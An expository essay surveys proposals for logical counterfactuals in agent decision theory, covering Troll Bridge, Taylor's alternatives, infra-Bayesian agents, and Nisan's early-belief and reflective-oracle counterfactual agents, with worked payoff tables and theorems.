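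The case is stronger against agents that use probabilities, since they should be able to take a calculated risk. Suppose an agent gives probability zero to anything that logic refutes. If its probability of crossing is zero, it crosses, and if its probability of staying is zero, it stays. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher expected utility, and stays if they tie. In this version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it gave crossing probability zero.

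Suppose it is provable that crossing gives −10, and suppose the agent crosses. Its probabilities respect the proof and staying gives 0, so crossing didn't look better to it. It must have crossed under the zero-probability rule, so the bridge blows up and crossing does give −10. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing gives −10, so the agent expects −10 from crossing and stays.

The proof doesn't use the probability that the troll strikes. If the agent put that probability at *p*, crossing would be worth 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, and the agent should cross whenever *p* is below one half. If the payoff from being blown up were −0.000001 instead of −10, the agent should cross unless it were more than 99.99999 per cent sure of being blown up. But the proof still holds in that case, and the agent still stays.

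Uncertainty about logic doesn't obviously solve the agent's problem. According to *Troll Bridge*, the agent will still refuse to cross if it believes the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one, which is short. The post considers a logical inductor that explores and meets the bridge repeatedly, with a troll that also punishes exploratory crossings. The inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. This argument is less secure than the others because the post omits its details. A simple learner that ignores proofs can keep crossing and collecting 10 if it starts out expecting crossing to be good.

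Some commenters thought that the agent's reasoning was sane. They argued that it would cross only if it had proved that crossing is safe. Such a proof would also establish that its logic is consistent, and only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency. The post's author replied with an example from chess. A player sees that moving her queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. But she reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she decides against the move. She judges the move by what it would show about her skill rather than by its effect on the game.

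After some debate, the author conceded that a player with an independent reason to think a move foolish may sensibly expect to play badly after making it. It seems crazy to expect this for a purely circular reason, where the move is foolish because it turns out badly, and it turns out badly because only a fool would make it. The author grants that the proof-based agent may have an independent reason, since it can never know that crossing is safe. The probabilistic agent has none, because it could have weighed the risk.

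Another commenter thought that the agent's conditional was the right one for an onlooker. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. But the agent is still deciding whether to step onto it, and the onlooker's inference is the wrong guide for that decision, as it was with the two bills.

The chicken rule and exploration are meant to prevent spurious proofs, but in each version of Troll Bridge, they or something equivalent make the circular argument possible. Dropping them brings back the five-and-ten problem, which arises far more often than situations like Troll Bridge. Demski later used Troll Bridge to test his own account of counterfactuals.

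### Jessica Taylor's two alternatives

The researcher Jessica Taylor thinks it is a mistake to look for logical counterfactuals at all. She imagines a robot that learns its source code is A and takes action X, believing as it chooses that it could have taken Y. A world in which A returns Y is contradictory, and we can't reason about it for long before the contradiction shows.

One of her alternatives, counterfactual nonrealism, is the view that there are only the acts the robot takes and the observations it gets, and no fact about what would have happened otherwise. Before it acts, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can work out which consequences follow from each act by material implication and choose the act with the best guaranteed result. Once it knows what it did, it can no longer learn anything from the implications about other acts.

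On this view, an act can be right only relative to what the agent has worked out. Taylor considers this a drawback, because an observer who has already computed the agent's output can't easily say whether the agent chose well. A nonrealist agent also has both of the problems above, because it uses the same implications as the proof-searching agent. It takes the 5 unless it has something like the chicken rule, and with that rule it refuses to cross the bridge. Taylor acknowledges both problems. Even if there are no facts about the other acts, the agent still has to evaluate them, and the implications it uses give the wrong answers.

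Her other alternative, which she came to prefer, lets the source code vary with the policy, because the same code can't produce two policies. If the robot had taken Y, it would have had a different policy, and so different code, say B. It would never have learned that its code was A. This imagined world contains no contradiction, but it differs from the actual one before the robot acts. Somebody must have programmed B, so something earlier must have been different, such as the initial conditions or the outcome of a random event. Schwarz's suggestion that the agent imagine being a different kind of agent works in much the same way.

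The spurious argument in the five-and-ten problem works only if the agent keeps its belief about its code while supposing that it takes the 10. Taylor's agent gives up that belief, so no contradiction follows and it doesn't need the chicken rule. What it should expect from taking the 10 then depends on which other code it imagines having.

Demski objects that this could go badly wrong. Suppose an agent has gone left many times and received 10, and knows that going right pays 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having code that goes right despite this experience. It might be most likely to have such code in a very different world, perhaps one where going right pays 100. The agent would then go right and get 5. Demski admits that he is guessing how such an agent would reason, because Taylor doesn't give a full decision procedure. Taylor replies that a logical counterfactual is stranger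 still. In her view, it is hard to imagine that going right maximises the agent's reward, and much easier to imagine that the agent is maximising something else or isn't a maximiser at all.

A commenter proposed making the smallest possible change, by imagining code identical to A except that it returns Y in this one situation. This gives sensible payoffs for the two bills, but it may not lead the agent to cross the bridge. A line of code that makes the agent cross no matter what is arguably a dumb reason for crossing, and Taylor accepts that a troll could punish it. She also accepts that the choice of alternative code is underdetermined in general. She regards her proposal as unfinished, but thinks it has a better chance than any theory built on contradictions. She may be right, but the proposal needs a standard for choosing among the programs the agent might have had, so it still faces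 the choice that thick counterfactuals require.

### Sets of environments

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, starts from a different difficulty. Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an agent has to be more complex than any hypothesis it works with, so it can't have an exact model of a world that contains itself. She addresses this by allowing hypotheses that describe only part of the world.

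Such a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The philosopher Isaac Levi called a closed set of this kind a credal set. For example, the hypothesis "the coin lands heads at least 30 per cent of the time" is the set of all distributions that give heads a probability of at least 0.3. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility across the set. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that this rule follows from natural axioms about preferences.

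In Newcomb's problem, the agent considers one environment for each prediction. If the predictor is perfect, the agent can't take both boxes when the prediction was one box. Kosoy and Appel still have to score this case, and they treat it as infinitely good. This is known as the Nirvana trick.

| | Predicted one box | Predicted both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only B | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
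| Agent takes both | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent gets an infinite reward for doing the impossible. It looks only at the worst case, which is never an infinitely good outcome, so contradictions don't affect its choice and it takes one box. A later version, in *formalizing newcombian problems with fuzzy infra bayesianism*, gets the same effect with "contributions", which resemble probability distributions but can add up to less than one. The agent minimises its losses, and the missing probability counts as no loss.

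The recommendation depends on what we put in the two impossible cells. If we use the usual payoffs of $0 and $1,001,000, the worst case is $0 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so the same rule recommends taking both. Marking the cells as impossible amounts to assuming that the prediction varies with the agent's policy. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about decision problems in general. Anyone who can try out different agents in a problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, which is most of the difficulty.

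The infra-Bayesian agent scores whole policies. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, it behaves like a version of EDT that gives no probability to wrong predictions, but the two differ in counterfactual mugging. There, a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if it lands tails. If it lands heads, she pays the agent a larger sum, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An EDT agent that sees tails keeps its money, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent pays because the policy of paying is worth more overall.

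Kosoy said in the interview that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this sort. An exception arises in the version with transparent boxes, where B is full only if the predictor expects the agent to leave the $1,000. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent takes both boxes whenever B is empty.

| On seeing B full, the agent | Predicted it would leave the $1,000 | Predicted it would take both | Worst case |
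|---|---|---|---|
| leaves the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| takes both | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The two policies now tie. If the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes, she leaves B empty, so the agent never sees B full and has no chance to prove her wrong.

The tie breaks if she fills B by mistake 1 per cent of the time when she expects the agent to take both. If she expects that of an agent that would leave the $1,000, the agent now has a 1 per cent chance of contradicting her, which makes the payoff in that cell infinite. Its worst case is therefore $1,000,000. For an agent that takes both, the worst case is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore leaves the $1,000. Kosoy's guarantees for repeated problems assume what she calls pseudocausality. Roughly, this means that the outcome may depend on what the agent would do in a situation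 only if that situation has a chance of arising.

### What an infra-Bayesian agent can learn

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) considers agents that have to learn which hypothesis is true. In one family of hypotheses, each hypothesis specifies one recommended action for every state and a lower limit on how well that action will turn out. It doesn't restrict the results of any other action, so an agent can hold the hypothesis without any opinion about what would happen if it did something else.

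This suggests a way out of the five-and-ten problem if the choice comes up repeatedly. Suppose one hypothesis is that taking the 10 pays at least 10, and another is that taking the 5 pays at least 5. Kosoy explains that the agent acts on the most optimistic hypothesis that fits its observations, so it tries the 10 and receives 10. The spurious proof kept the agent from trying the 10, but a hypothesis that the 10 pays nothing can't. The agent also doesn't need the chicken rule, since it doesn't choose by proving things about itself. It could cross the troll's bridge for the same reason, provided that the troll doesn't count optimism as a dumb reason. This shows only that an agent can avoid the circular argument by not reasoning in that way. An agent that also believed whatever it could prove would still need an answer to it.

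The guarantees are weaker than they may sound. Regret usually measures how far an agent falls short of a standard such as the best hypothesis in hindsight. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* instead compares the agent with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, which it notes is an easier standard. Suppose an agent's only hypothesis is the true one that the 5 pays at least 5. The agent can then take the 5 forever with no regret by this measure. It does better only if someone has given it a hypothesis about the 10. Optimism is also risky when mistakes are permanent, since an untested hypothesis that predicts a high payoff may lead the agent to try a dangerous act.

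*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a working implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent, which had lower worst-case regret than classical reinforcement learning and found the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem. The Newcomb result is a modest test, because Kosoy says that a classical learner also reaches the best reward when it plays the original problem repeatedly. She claims that infra-Bayesian agents do better in other Newcomb-like games, where the classical learner can fail.

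In 2025 Kosoy presented a simple formalism that makes it easier to see where the counterfactuals come from. To apply FDT in it, someone must supply a separate probability distribution for each policy. An infra-Bayesian agent instead has a single belief that leaves its own policy open, and supposing a policy removes some of the ambiguity in that belief. She now calls this approach "disambiguative decision theory".

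In the coin-guessing example, suppose the agent has guessed heads and the coin shows tails. One possible belief contains every mixture of "guess heads, coin tails" and "guess tails, coin tails", and another contains every mixture of "guess heads, coin tails" and "guess tails, coin heads". Neither belief fixes a probability for the guess, so the agent can suppose that it guesses tails without dividing by zero. If it had guessed tails, it would have won under the first belief and lost under the second. These are Nisan's two thin counterfactuals, written as beliefs. Both fit what the agent saw, and the worst-case rule doesn't favour either.

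The thick choice is therefore now part of the model, but in a repeated problem the agent can test it by guessing tails next time and looking at the coin. The result is evidence about the earlier round only if both rounds work the same way, which is a reasonable assumption about coins. An agent that faces a choice only once can't run this test and must rely on the beliefs it already had.

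## Can an agent use its earlier, less informed beliefs?

A logical inductor produces a new set of probabilities every day, so an agent that uses one can draw on its earlier beliefs. On some early day, stage *k*, the agent hasn't worked out what it will do, so it gives each act a reasonable probability and can condition on any of them. By the day of the decision, stage *n*, it knows much more, including which act it will take, and conditioning on any other act gives 0/0. Perhaps the agent could use its stage *k* beliefs about what each act leads to, and its stage *n* beliefs for everything else.

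UDT does something similar when it evaluates acts using the agent's prior. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out that "I do *a*" is neither a contradiction nor a tautology for an agent that doesn't yet know its own policy. A logical inductor has no fixed prior to return to, but it does have earlier stages.

### Exploring early

Ordinary exploration fails in Agent Simulates Predictor because the predictor can't foresee it. *Predictable Exploration* proposes basing exploration on an inductor that has run for less time, and Nisan worked out a version of this in February 2018.

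In Nisan's version, the agent explores if this self-referring sentence is true: "stage *k* gives this sentence a probability below ε." As with ordinary exploration, traders keep the stage-*k* probability close to ε, so the agent's exploration can't be predicted at stage *k*. But the predictor runs until stage *n* − 1, so it can compute the stage-*k* probability and check whether the agent will explore. A similar sentence determines which act the agent explores.

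When the agent is nearly certain at stage *n* that it won't take an act, it values that act by its stage-*k* expectation, conditional on exploring and taking the act. If a predictor foresees that the agent will explore by taking both boxes, it leaves the opaque box empty, so taking both is worth $1,000. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000, so the agent takes one.

The drawback is that an inductor that has run for less time knows less. The agent values the acts it won't take as if it had learned nothing since stage *k*.

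### A coin that the predictor cannot see

Nisan shows why this matters by adding a logical coin X to the problem. X is the sentence "stage *n* − 1 gives this sentence a probability below one half." The predictor's probability for X stays near one half, but the agent can check at stage *n* whether X is true. The agent gets a bonus of $1,000,000 for taking both boxes when X is true, so its utility is

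U = 10⁶ × (the predictor's probability that the agent takes one box) + 10³ if the agent takes both + 10⁶ if the agent takes both and X is true.

If we ignore the rare exploration, the payoffs are:

| What the agent does | X false | X true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always takes both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $501,000 |
| Takes both only if X is true | $500,000 | $1,501,000 | $1,000,500 |

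The agent should take both boxes only if X is true. The predictor then assigns a probability of one half to the agent taking one box, which accounts for $500,000 in each cell of the bottom row.

Suppose the agent follows this policy, the predictor knows it, and X is false. The agent correctly values taking one box at $500,000. It is sure that it won't take both, so it values that act by its stage-*k* beliefs. The first term of the formula contributes nothing because the predictor would have foreseen the exploration. Taking both still earns $1,000, and at stage *k* the bonus has a probability of one half. The total is 10³ + 0.5 × 10⁶, or $501,000, so the agent takes both boxes after all, even though it already knows that it won't get the bonus.

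So the agent can't keep following the best policy. It can settle on always taking one box, since $501,000 is less than $1,000,000. This costs it only $500 on average, but with a bonus of $1.9 million, the same mistake would cost about $450,000.

### Adding what the agent has learned

At stage *k*, whether X is true is independent of which act the agent explores. Its stage-*k* value for taking both boxes is therefore an average of two figures, one for X true and one for X false, each with a weight of one half. Nisan's remedy keeps the two figures and replaces the weights with the stage-*n* probabilities of X. If the agent knows that X is false, all the weight goes to the figure for X false:

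| | One box | Both boxes, stage-*k* beliefs alone | Both boxes, with X from stage *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| X false | $500,000 | $501,000 | $1,000 |
| X true | $1,000,000 | $1,501,000 | $1,501,000 |

The agent now takes one box when X is false and both when X is true, as it should. In general, Nisan defines the probability of φ on the supposition ψ as

P*ₙ*(φ | ψ) := Σ*_y* P*ₖ*(φ | ψ and Y = *y*) · P*ₙ*(Y = *y*).

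Here ψ might be "the agent takes both boxes" and φ might be "the agent gets the bonus". Y is whatever the agent holds fixed when it imagines doing something else. The agent uses its stage-*k* beliefs to work out what follows from the act for each value of Y, and its stage-*n* beliefs for the probability of each value. It never has to condition on ψ at stage *n*, when ψ has probability near zero.

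Nisan requires Y to be independent of the act at stage *k*. Without this requirement, Y could be the predictor's forecast. An agent that knows at stage *n* that the forecast is "one box" would then hold the forecast fixed, value taking both boxes at $1,001,000, and take both. But at stage *k* the forecast depends on the act, because the predictor foresees exploration, so the requirement excludes this choice of Y while still allowing Y to be the coin. The early beliefs thus supply some of the information about dependence that FDT takes from its graph.

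### Why this is a privacy problem

Usually the agent has learned many things since stage *k*, and some of them are correlated with its act. Let X now stand for all of these facts together. Nisan wants a Y that preserves as much of X as possible but reveals nothing about the act.

Statistical agencies face a similar problem when they publish figures based on confidential records. *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk?* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2024) quotes an older definition under which a release discloses a record if it lets someone determine that record more accurately than they otherwise could. Differential privacy, a framework for protecting individuals' data in statistical analysis (Vadhan, *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, 2017), limits such leaks by adding noise. In Nisan's problem, the act is the confidential record and Y is the published figure. Differential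 privacy normally tolerates a small leak, but Nisan allows none.

He measured how much of X survives by mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Let A be the act. Then

H(X | A) = H(X; Y | A) + H(X | A, Y).

The left side is the uncertainty about X that remains once we know the act. It is the sum of what Y reveals about X given the act and the uncertainty that remains once we also know Y. Y therefore reveals the most when the last term is zero, which means that the act and Y together determine X. Such a Y is the same kind of variable as the hidden variable Z in *Counterfactuals, thick and thin*, which is independent of the act and determines the outcome together with it.

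Nisan builds Y by matching slices of probability. He takes the smallest slice left under any act, matches it with an equal slice under every other act, makes these one value of Y, and repeats until nothing is left. For example, suppose that at stage *k* a sentence has a probability of 0.9 if the agent takes one box and 0.6 if it takes both. One possible result is:

| Value of Y | Probability | Sentence if one box | Sentence if both |
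|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | false | false |
| 2 | 0.3 | true | false |
| 3 | 0.6 | true | true |

Y has the same probabilities under either act, so knowing Y gives no information about the act. If the agent takes one box and the sentence is false, Y must be 1, and the sentence would also have been false if the agent had taken both. But the procedure can match a slice with any other that is still available, so it could equally well match the first slice with 0.1 of the cases in which the agent takes both and the sentence is true. The sentence would then have been true if the agent had taken both.

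### The theorem and the retraction

Nisan claimed a theorem for problems in which one can quickly compute the utility from the agent's act, the probabilities that earlier stages give to each act, and self-referring sentences like the coin. For any such problem, there is a logical inductor, with a suitable *k* and Y for each *n*, that lets the agent do at least as well as any agent that always takes the same act, apart from a shortfall that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. This standard is modest, since an agent that always takes one box meets it in the coin example.

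The proof sketch first assumes that the agent takes the best constant act. The agent can accurately value the act it takes. If *k* is earlier than the stage of the weakest predictor, all the predictors anticipate the exploration. The agent's values for the other acts then match what an agent known for taking them would get, so the best act gets the highest value and the agent takes it. An inductor that predicts the agent will take the best act is therefore right. Nisan ensures that the inductor makes this prediction by adding a well-funded trader that bets on it. Garrabrant uses a wealthy trader for the opposite purpose, to keep an agent taking $5 when it could have $10. Someone also has to choose *k* and Y, and Nisan hoped that later work would let the inductor's traders find Y themselves.

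He then commented that the proposal "doesn't quite work". The theorem and the examples hold only if Y maximises the unconditional mutual information H(X; Y), but he had maximised H(X; Y | A).

In the logical coin example, let M record whether the act matches the coin X, where taking both boxes matches "true" and taking one matches "false". If the agent explores each act half the time, M is independent of the act at stage *k*. The act and M together determine X, so given the act, M provides one bit of information about X. X itself also provides one bit, so Nisan's original measure rates M and X equally. But suppose X is false, the agent is about to take one box, and it uses M as its Y. Holding the match fixed, it concludes that X would have been true if it had taken both boxes. It therefore values taking both at $1,001,000, which is further from the truth than the $501,000 it started with.

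The corrected measure avoids this mistake. If the act is unknown, M gives no information about X, so H(X; M) is zero. H(X; X) is one bit, so the agent holds the coin fixed.

The more damaging problem, which Nisan also acknowledges in the comment, is that "the choice of X is doing a lot of work" and that making X "sufficiently rich" is not enough. If somebody had started with M as the thing to preserve, the corrected measure would have selected M, and the agent would again have believed that taking both boxes turns the coin. Including both X and M doesn't help, because they tie. Each reveals one bit about the pair, which is the most that any variable independent of the act can reveal. The same problem arises with Nisan's covered coin, where the probabilities don't favour holding the coin fixed over holding "guess differs from coin" fixed.

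The utility function doesn't settle the matter either. The bonus goes to an agent that takes both boxes when X is true, but one could equally say that it goes to an agent that takes both boxes when its act matches the coin. X is settled before the agent acts and M is not, but that isn't enough to justify holding X fixed. The predictor's forecast is also settled beforehand, and an agent that holds it fixed takes both boxes in Agent Simulates Predictor. The proposal was supposed to show that the act makes a difference to the match but not to the coin, yet someone must already know this to choose the right X.

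### How early is early enough?

Somebody also has to choose the stage *k*. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski 2017) examines this choice in a more general scheme, where the agent picks a policy at an early stage. The policy is a program that takes the later beliefs as input and returns an act. In effect, Nisan's agent always picks a program that compares acts by Nisan's counterfactuals.

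The general scheme handles some cases that Nisan only hoped to handle. One is counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, in which a hard calculation replaces the coin toss. The agent pays if the calculation is too hard for the early stage. Otherwise, one can choose an even earlier stage, but the agent's beliefs there are worse. Demski calls the scheme "a dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on how early to go. He also thinks it fails on Troll Bridge, because the stage that picks the policy must get later as *n* grows and will eventually find the circular proof. He had not checked that argument in detail, and a commenter doubted it.

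Each stage gives its own account of what would follow from each act, and Demski sees no stage whose account is correct. Another commenter argued that no general rule could find the right stage, because avoiding one so early that it uses too little information, or so late that it uses too much, requires already knowing which information to use.

*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, a forum post about a later version of UDT, nevertheless recommends a rule for judging how an act affects situations that didn't arise. The agent should use the beliefs of its latest version that "didn't know which way things would go", which knows as much as possible without having seen how things turned out. An agent usually does better by thinking for longer, because it can then fit its act to what it learns, but this fails when an opponent can see a commitment the agent makes now and can't foresee what it will decide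 later. The post describes its author as still somewhat confused about when to defer to a past self. The rule also relies on the agent's beliefs about which situations its act affects, which may be wrong at an early stage.

Nisan returned to the problem in July 2018 with *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, which proposes a test. The agent receives an accurate prior and an observation that may reveal whether it is going to explore. It must give a probability distribution over outcomes for every act. The agent can condition on every act if it ignores the observation, but this wastes what it has learned. If it updates on the observation, some acts may have probability zero, and it can't condition on those. Nisan calls exploration "a hack" and would prefer a theory that used only the uncertainty an agent has before it finishes thinking.

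An agent does well on his test if it gets high utility and its distribution for the act it actually takes is accurate. The test doesn't directly score its distributions for the other acts. An agent that takes the best act can therefore pass even if those distributions are badly wrong, as long as the errors don't make another act look better than the one it takes.

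## Can an agent choose the counterfactual that serves its goals best?

The test in Nisan's *An environment for studying counterfactuals* requires an agent to value every act, including acts that its observation has just ruled out. In September 2018 he proposed an agent for a slightly changed version of the test. Before observing anything, this agent calculates how much utility it could expect under each thin counterfactual that fits its prior. It adopts the one with the highest expected utility, so its notion of a counterfactual depends directly on its own preferences.

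If an agent may hold whatever view makes its prospects look best, we would expect it to decide that some bad act would have turned out well. Nisan guards against this wishful thinking with a prior that correctly describes how the agent itself behaves.

### The test environment

The environment has a hidden state S, whose values are equally likely. A variable E, independent of S, controls exploration. With probability 1 − ε, the agent may act as it likes. Otherwise, it must take a random act specified by E. The utility U depends only on the act A, the hidden state S, and possibly chance.

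The agent sees an observation O that is different for each combination of E and S, but it doesn't know which observation corresponds to which combination. Its prior gives the correct joint distribution of exploration, observation, act and utility, but leaves out the hidden state.

Suppose there are two states and two acts, each labelled 0 and 1, and the agent gets 1 if its act matches the state and 0 otherwise. There are then six possible observations, which I to N can label:

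| | Free to choose | Must take 0 | Must take 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0 | I | K (pays 1) | M (pays 0) |
| State 1 | J | L (pays 0) | N (pays 1) |

The agent can work out the columns from its prior, because each observation occurs with only one value of E, but it can't work out the rows that way. Suppose it sees I and wants to know what it would get by taking 1. When exploration makes it take 1, it either sees M and gets 0 or sees N and gets 1. The answer depends on whether M or N shares a hidden state with I.

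A thin counterfactual here is a way of matching up the columns. Either observation in each "must take" column can go with I, so there are four rules. With *n* states and *m* acts, there are (*n*!)^*m* rules. One of the four is the silly rule from the coin example, which matches I with K and N, and J with L and M. Under this rule, the agent holds fixed whether its act matches the state and lets the state change with the act.

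### What the reflective oracle is for

The prior has to describe the agent's actions correctly, but those actions depend on the prior. If the agent tried to find the prior by simulating the environment, it would have to simulate itself running the same simulation, and the calculation would never end. There may also be no consistent answer, since a program that could predict its own action could do the opposite of what it predicted.

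*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an idealised oracle that gets around this. A program can query the oracle about whether another program returns 1 with a probability greater than *p*, even if that other program also uses the oracle. The answer is correct when the probability is above or below *p*, but may be random when it is exactly *p*.

This freedom removes the contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to return 1, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. No fixed answer is correct. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly one half, and either answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle which handles all such questions exists. An ordinary halting oracle would not be enough, because it can't in general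 predict programs that also have access to a halting oracle.

They use the device to build agents that follow CDT. In their example, act 0 pays $20 and act 1 pays $15. The agent writes a small program that returns 1 with probability

(*u*(1) − *u*(0) + 1)/2,

where *u*(1) and *u*(0) are the utilities of the two acts on a scale from 0 to 1. If $20 is worth 1 and $15 is worth 0.75, the probability is 0.375. The agent asks the oracle whether this exceeds one half, hears that it doesn't, and takes act 0. It never has to simulate itself. However, the payoffs of both acts come from a function that takes the act as an input, and Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agent already has this function. The oracle deals with the self-reference, but somebody else must supply the counterfactual.

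Nisan uses the oracle for the self-reference too. The oracle makes the agent's prior true of a world that contains the agent, and it breaks ties between equally good options in whatever way keeps the prior true. He then needs a separate method for choosing the counterfactual.

### How the agent picks a rule

To value an act under a given rule, the agent uses the rule to infer the hidden state from its observation. It then forgets the observation, keeps the state, and conditions on the act. This never gives 0/0, because exploration might have made the agent take any act in that same state.

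The result is a weighted average. Let *x* be what the act pays when exploration imposes it in what the rule says is the same state, and let *y* be what it pays when the agent chooses it freely on this observation. If the agent chooses it with probability π, and there are *m* acts, the act's value is

(ε*x*/*m* + (1 − ε)π*y*) / (ε/*m* + (1 − ε)π).

A false rule can get *x* wrong, but it can't change *y*, which comes straight from the prior.

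The agent scores each rule by averaging, over its prior, the value of the act that looks best on each observation. In cases of exploration, it uses the value actually obtained. It adopts the rule with the highest score and reports the values that rule gives. The environment then carries out the act with the highest reported value, unless exploration overrides it.

Nisan describes the score as the utility that would result if the agent used the rule. This description is itself a counterfactual, but he says the agent doesn't need another thin counterfactual to interpret it, because the agent is a program and programs come with a thick notion of a counterfactual. Presumably he means that anyone can put a different rule into the code and run it again. If so, the choice of a thin counterfactual depends on a thick one that programmers already have.

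The algorithm doesn't quite do this, because it changes the rule but keeps the prior, which describes the agent as it actually behaves. If the agent really used another rule, it might behave differently, and the prior would then be different too. A rule can therefore get a high score for recommending an act that would turn out badly.

### A test for wishful thinking

In the matching example, the false rule that makes the agent's prospects look best swaps the two states under exploration, putting I with L and N, and J with K and M. An agent that sees I and uses this rule thinks taking 1 would yield 1, when it would actually yield 0.

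Let ε be 0.1, so that exploration imposes each act with a probability of 0.05, and let *q* be how often the agent takes the wrong act when it is free to choose. The true rule always gives the right act a value of 1 and the wrong act a value of 0. The rival rule gives the wrong act a value of 0.05/(0.05 + 0.9*q*), so its value falls as the agent takes it more often:

| How often the agent takes the wrong act | Right act, true rule | Right act, rival rule | Wrong act, rival rule |
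|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1 per cent of the time | 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Half the time | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Always | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |

The illusion lasts only as long as the agent doesn't act on it. If the agent takes the wrong act at all, the prior includes the bad results, the rival rule scores less than 1, and the agent adopts the true rule and stops taking the wrong act. So the only consistent possibility is that it never takes the wrong act when it is free to choose.

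In that case the two rules tie at 1, and the rival rule would still recommend the wrong act. If the oracle ever broke the tie in favor of the rival rule, the agent would sometimes take the wrong act, the prior would reflect this, and there would be no tie. So the oracle must always break the tie in favor of the true rule. The silly rule that holds the match fixed scores only 0.97, because it undervalues the right act in one of the two states. The agent thus has a reason of its own to hold the hidden state fixed, which the bare probabilities didn't give it.

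But this example is favorable to the agent, because the truth already offers the highest possible utility, which a false rule can equal but can't beat. Suppose instead that a safe act always yields 0.5, while a risky act yields 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 0. The best policy is to take the risky act only in state 1, which yields 0.75 on average. If the agent follows this policy, a rule that swaps the results of risky exploration assigns the risky act a value of 1 in state 0 and 0.95 in state 1. Its score is 0.97, well above the true rule's 0.75, so the agent would abandon the best policy.

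The agent can't adopt the false rule all the time either. If it always took the risk in state 0, the value of doing so would fall to 0.05 and the true rule would score higher again. The two rules score the same, 0.75, when the agent takes the risk in state 0 about 4.5 per cent of the time, and the oracle breaks the tie in the proportion that produces this frequency. The agent receives 0.739 on average when it isn't exploring, slightly less than the best possible. A little wishful thinking therefore remains, but it shrinks as exploration becomes rarer. With an exploration rate of 1 per cent, the agent takes the bad risk only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

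### The two theorems

One of Nisan's theorems concerns accuracy. Suppose utility is bounded by U_max and the agent isn't exploring. Then with probability at least 1 − √ε, the value that the agent reports for the act it takes is within

4 · U_max · √ε

of the act's true expected utility in the actual hidden state. When ε is 0.1 and utilities run from 0 to 1, this margin is 1.26, so the theorem says nothing about the examples above. When ε is 0.0001, the value is within 0.04 with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

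The proof relies on the weighted average. A false rule can distort only the part that comes from exploration, which has little weight for an act that the agent often chooses. Most of the time, the agent takes an act that it often chooses. The theorem gives no such guarantee for acts that the agent doesn't take. Their values come entirely from exploration, so a false rule can make them completely wrong.

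The other theorem is that the agent gets as much expected utility as possible. While exploring, it gets the expected utility of acting randomly. The rest of the time, it does as well as an agent that knows the hidden state. Nisan argues that the chosen rule scores highest of all the rules, so it scores at least as high as the true rule, whose score equals this optimum.

This argument also requires the chosen rule's score to equal the utility the agent actually gets. Nisan's proof treats the two as equal, but the accuracy theorem shows only that they are usually close. In the example with the safe act, the score is 0.75 and the agent gets 0.739, so the theorem Nisan is proving isn't exactly true as stated.

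The damage is small. For any one act, the possible error times the probability of choosing that act is at most ε/(*m*(1 − ε)) times the range of possible utilities. The agent chooses freely only 1 − ε of the time, so summing over the *m* acts gives a total shortfall of at most ε times the range. In the example, this limit is 0.1 and the actual shortfall is about 0.01. Nisan's agent is therefore nearly optimal when it rarely explores, which is most of what he wanted.

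This defence depends mostly on the accurate prior. People who flatter themselves usually have a poor record of their own past behaviour, or ignore it. An agent with a mistaken prior could keep taking the wrong act while believing it never does, and the rival rule would still have a perfect score.

The agent also probably doesn't need to consult its goals. In the matching example, it takes 0 when it sees I and gets 1. Utility depends only on the act and the state, and taking 0 under exploration gives 1 with K and 0 with L, so I must be paired with K. Similar reasoning from J fixes the other column. An agent that chose the rule that best fits its prior would find the true one, and would also avoid the wishful mistake in the example with the safe act. But fit can't decide between rules for an act that the agent never chooses freely. For such an act, the preference for high scores works like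 the optimism of Kosoy's infra-Bayesian agents. It pushes the agent towards the untried act, and any bad results enter the prior.

The agent's goals also limit what it learns. If an act has the same utility in every state, how the rule matches the observations for that act doesn't affect any score, so the agent has no reason to prefer the true answer about which state it would have been in. Another agent that cared about the state could settle on a different rule in the same environment. With Nisan's method, an agent learns as much of the true counterfactual as its utilities require, and may get the rest wrong.

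### Where the agent fails

Nisan lists several problems that his agent doesn't solve. One is Troll Bridge, in which a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. The environment can't represent this problem because utility depends only on the act and the hidden state, not on whether the agent was exploring. Nisan says that if someone changed the environment to allow it, the agent would be afraid to cross.

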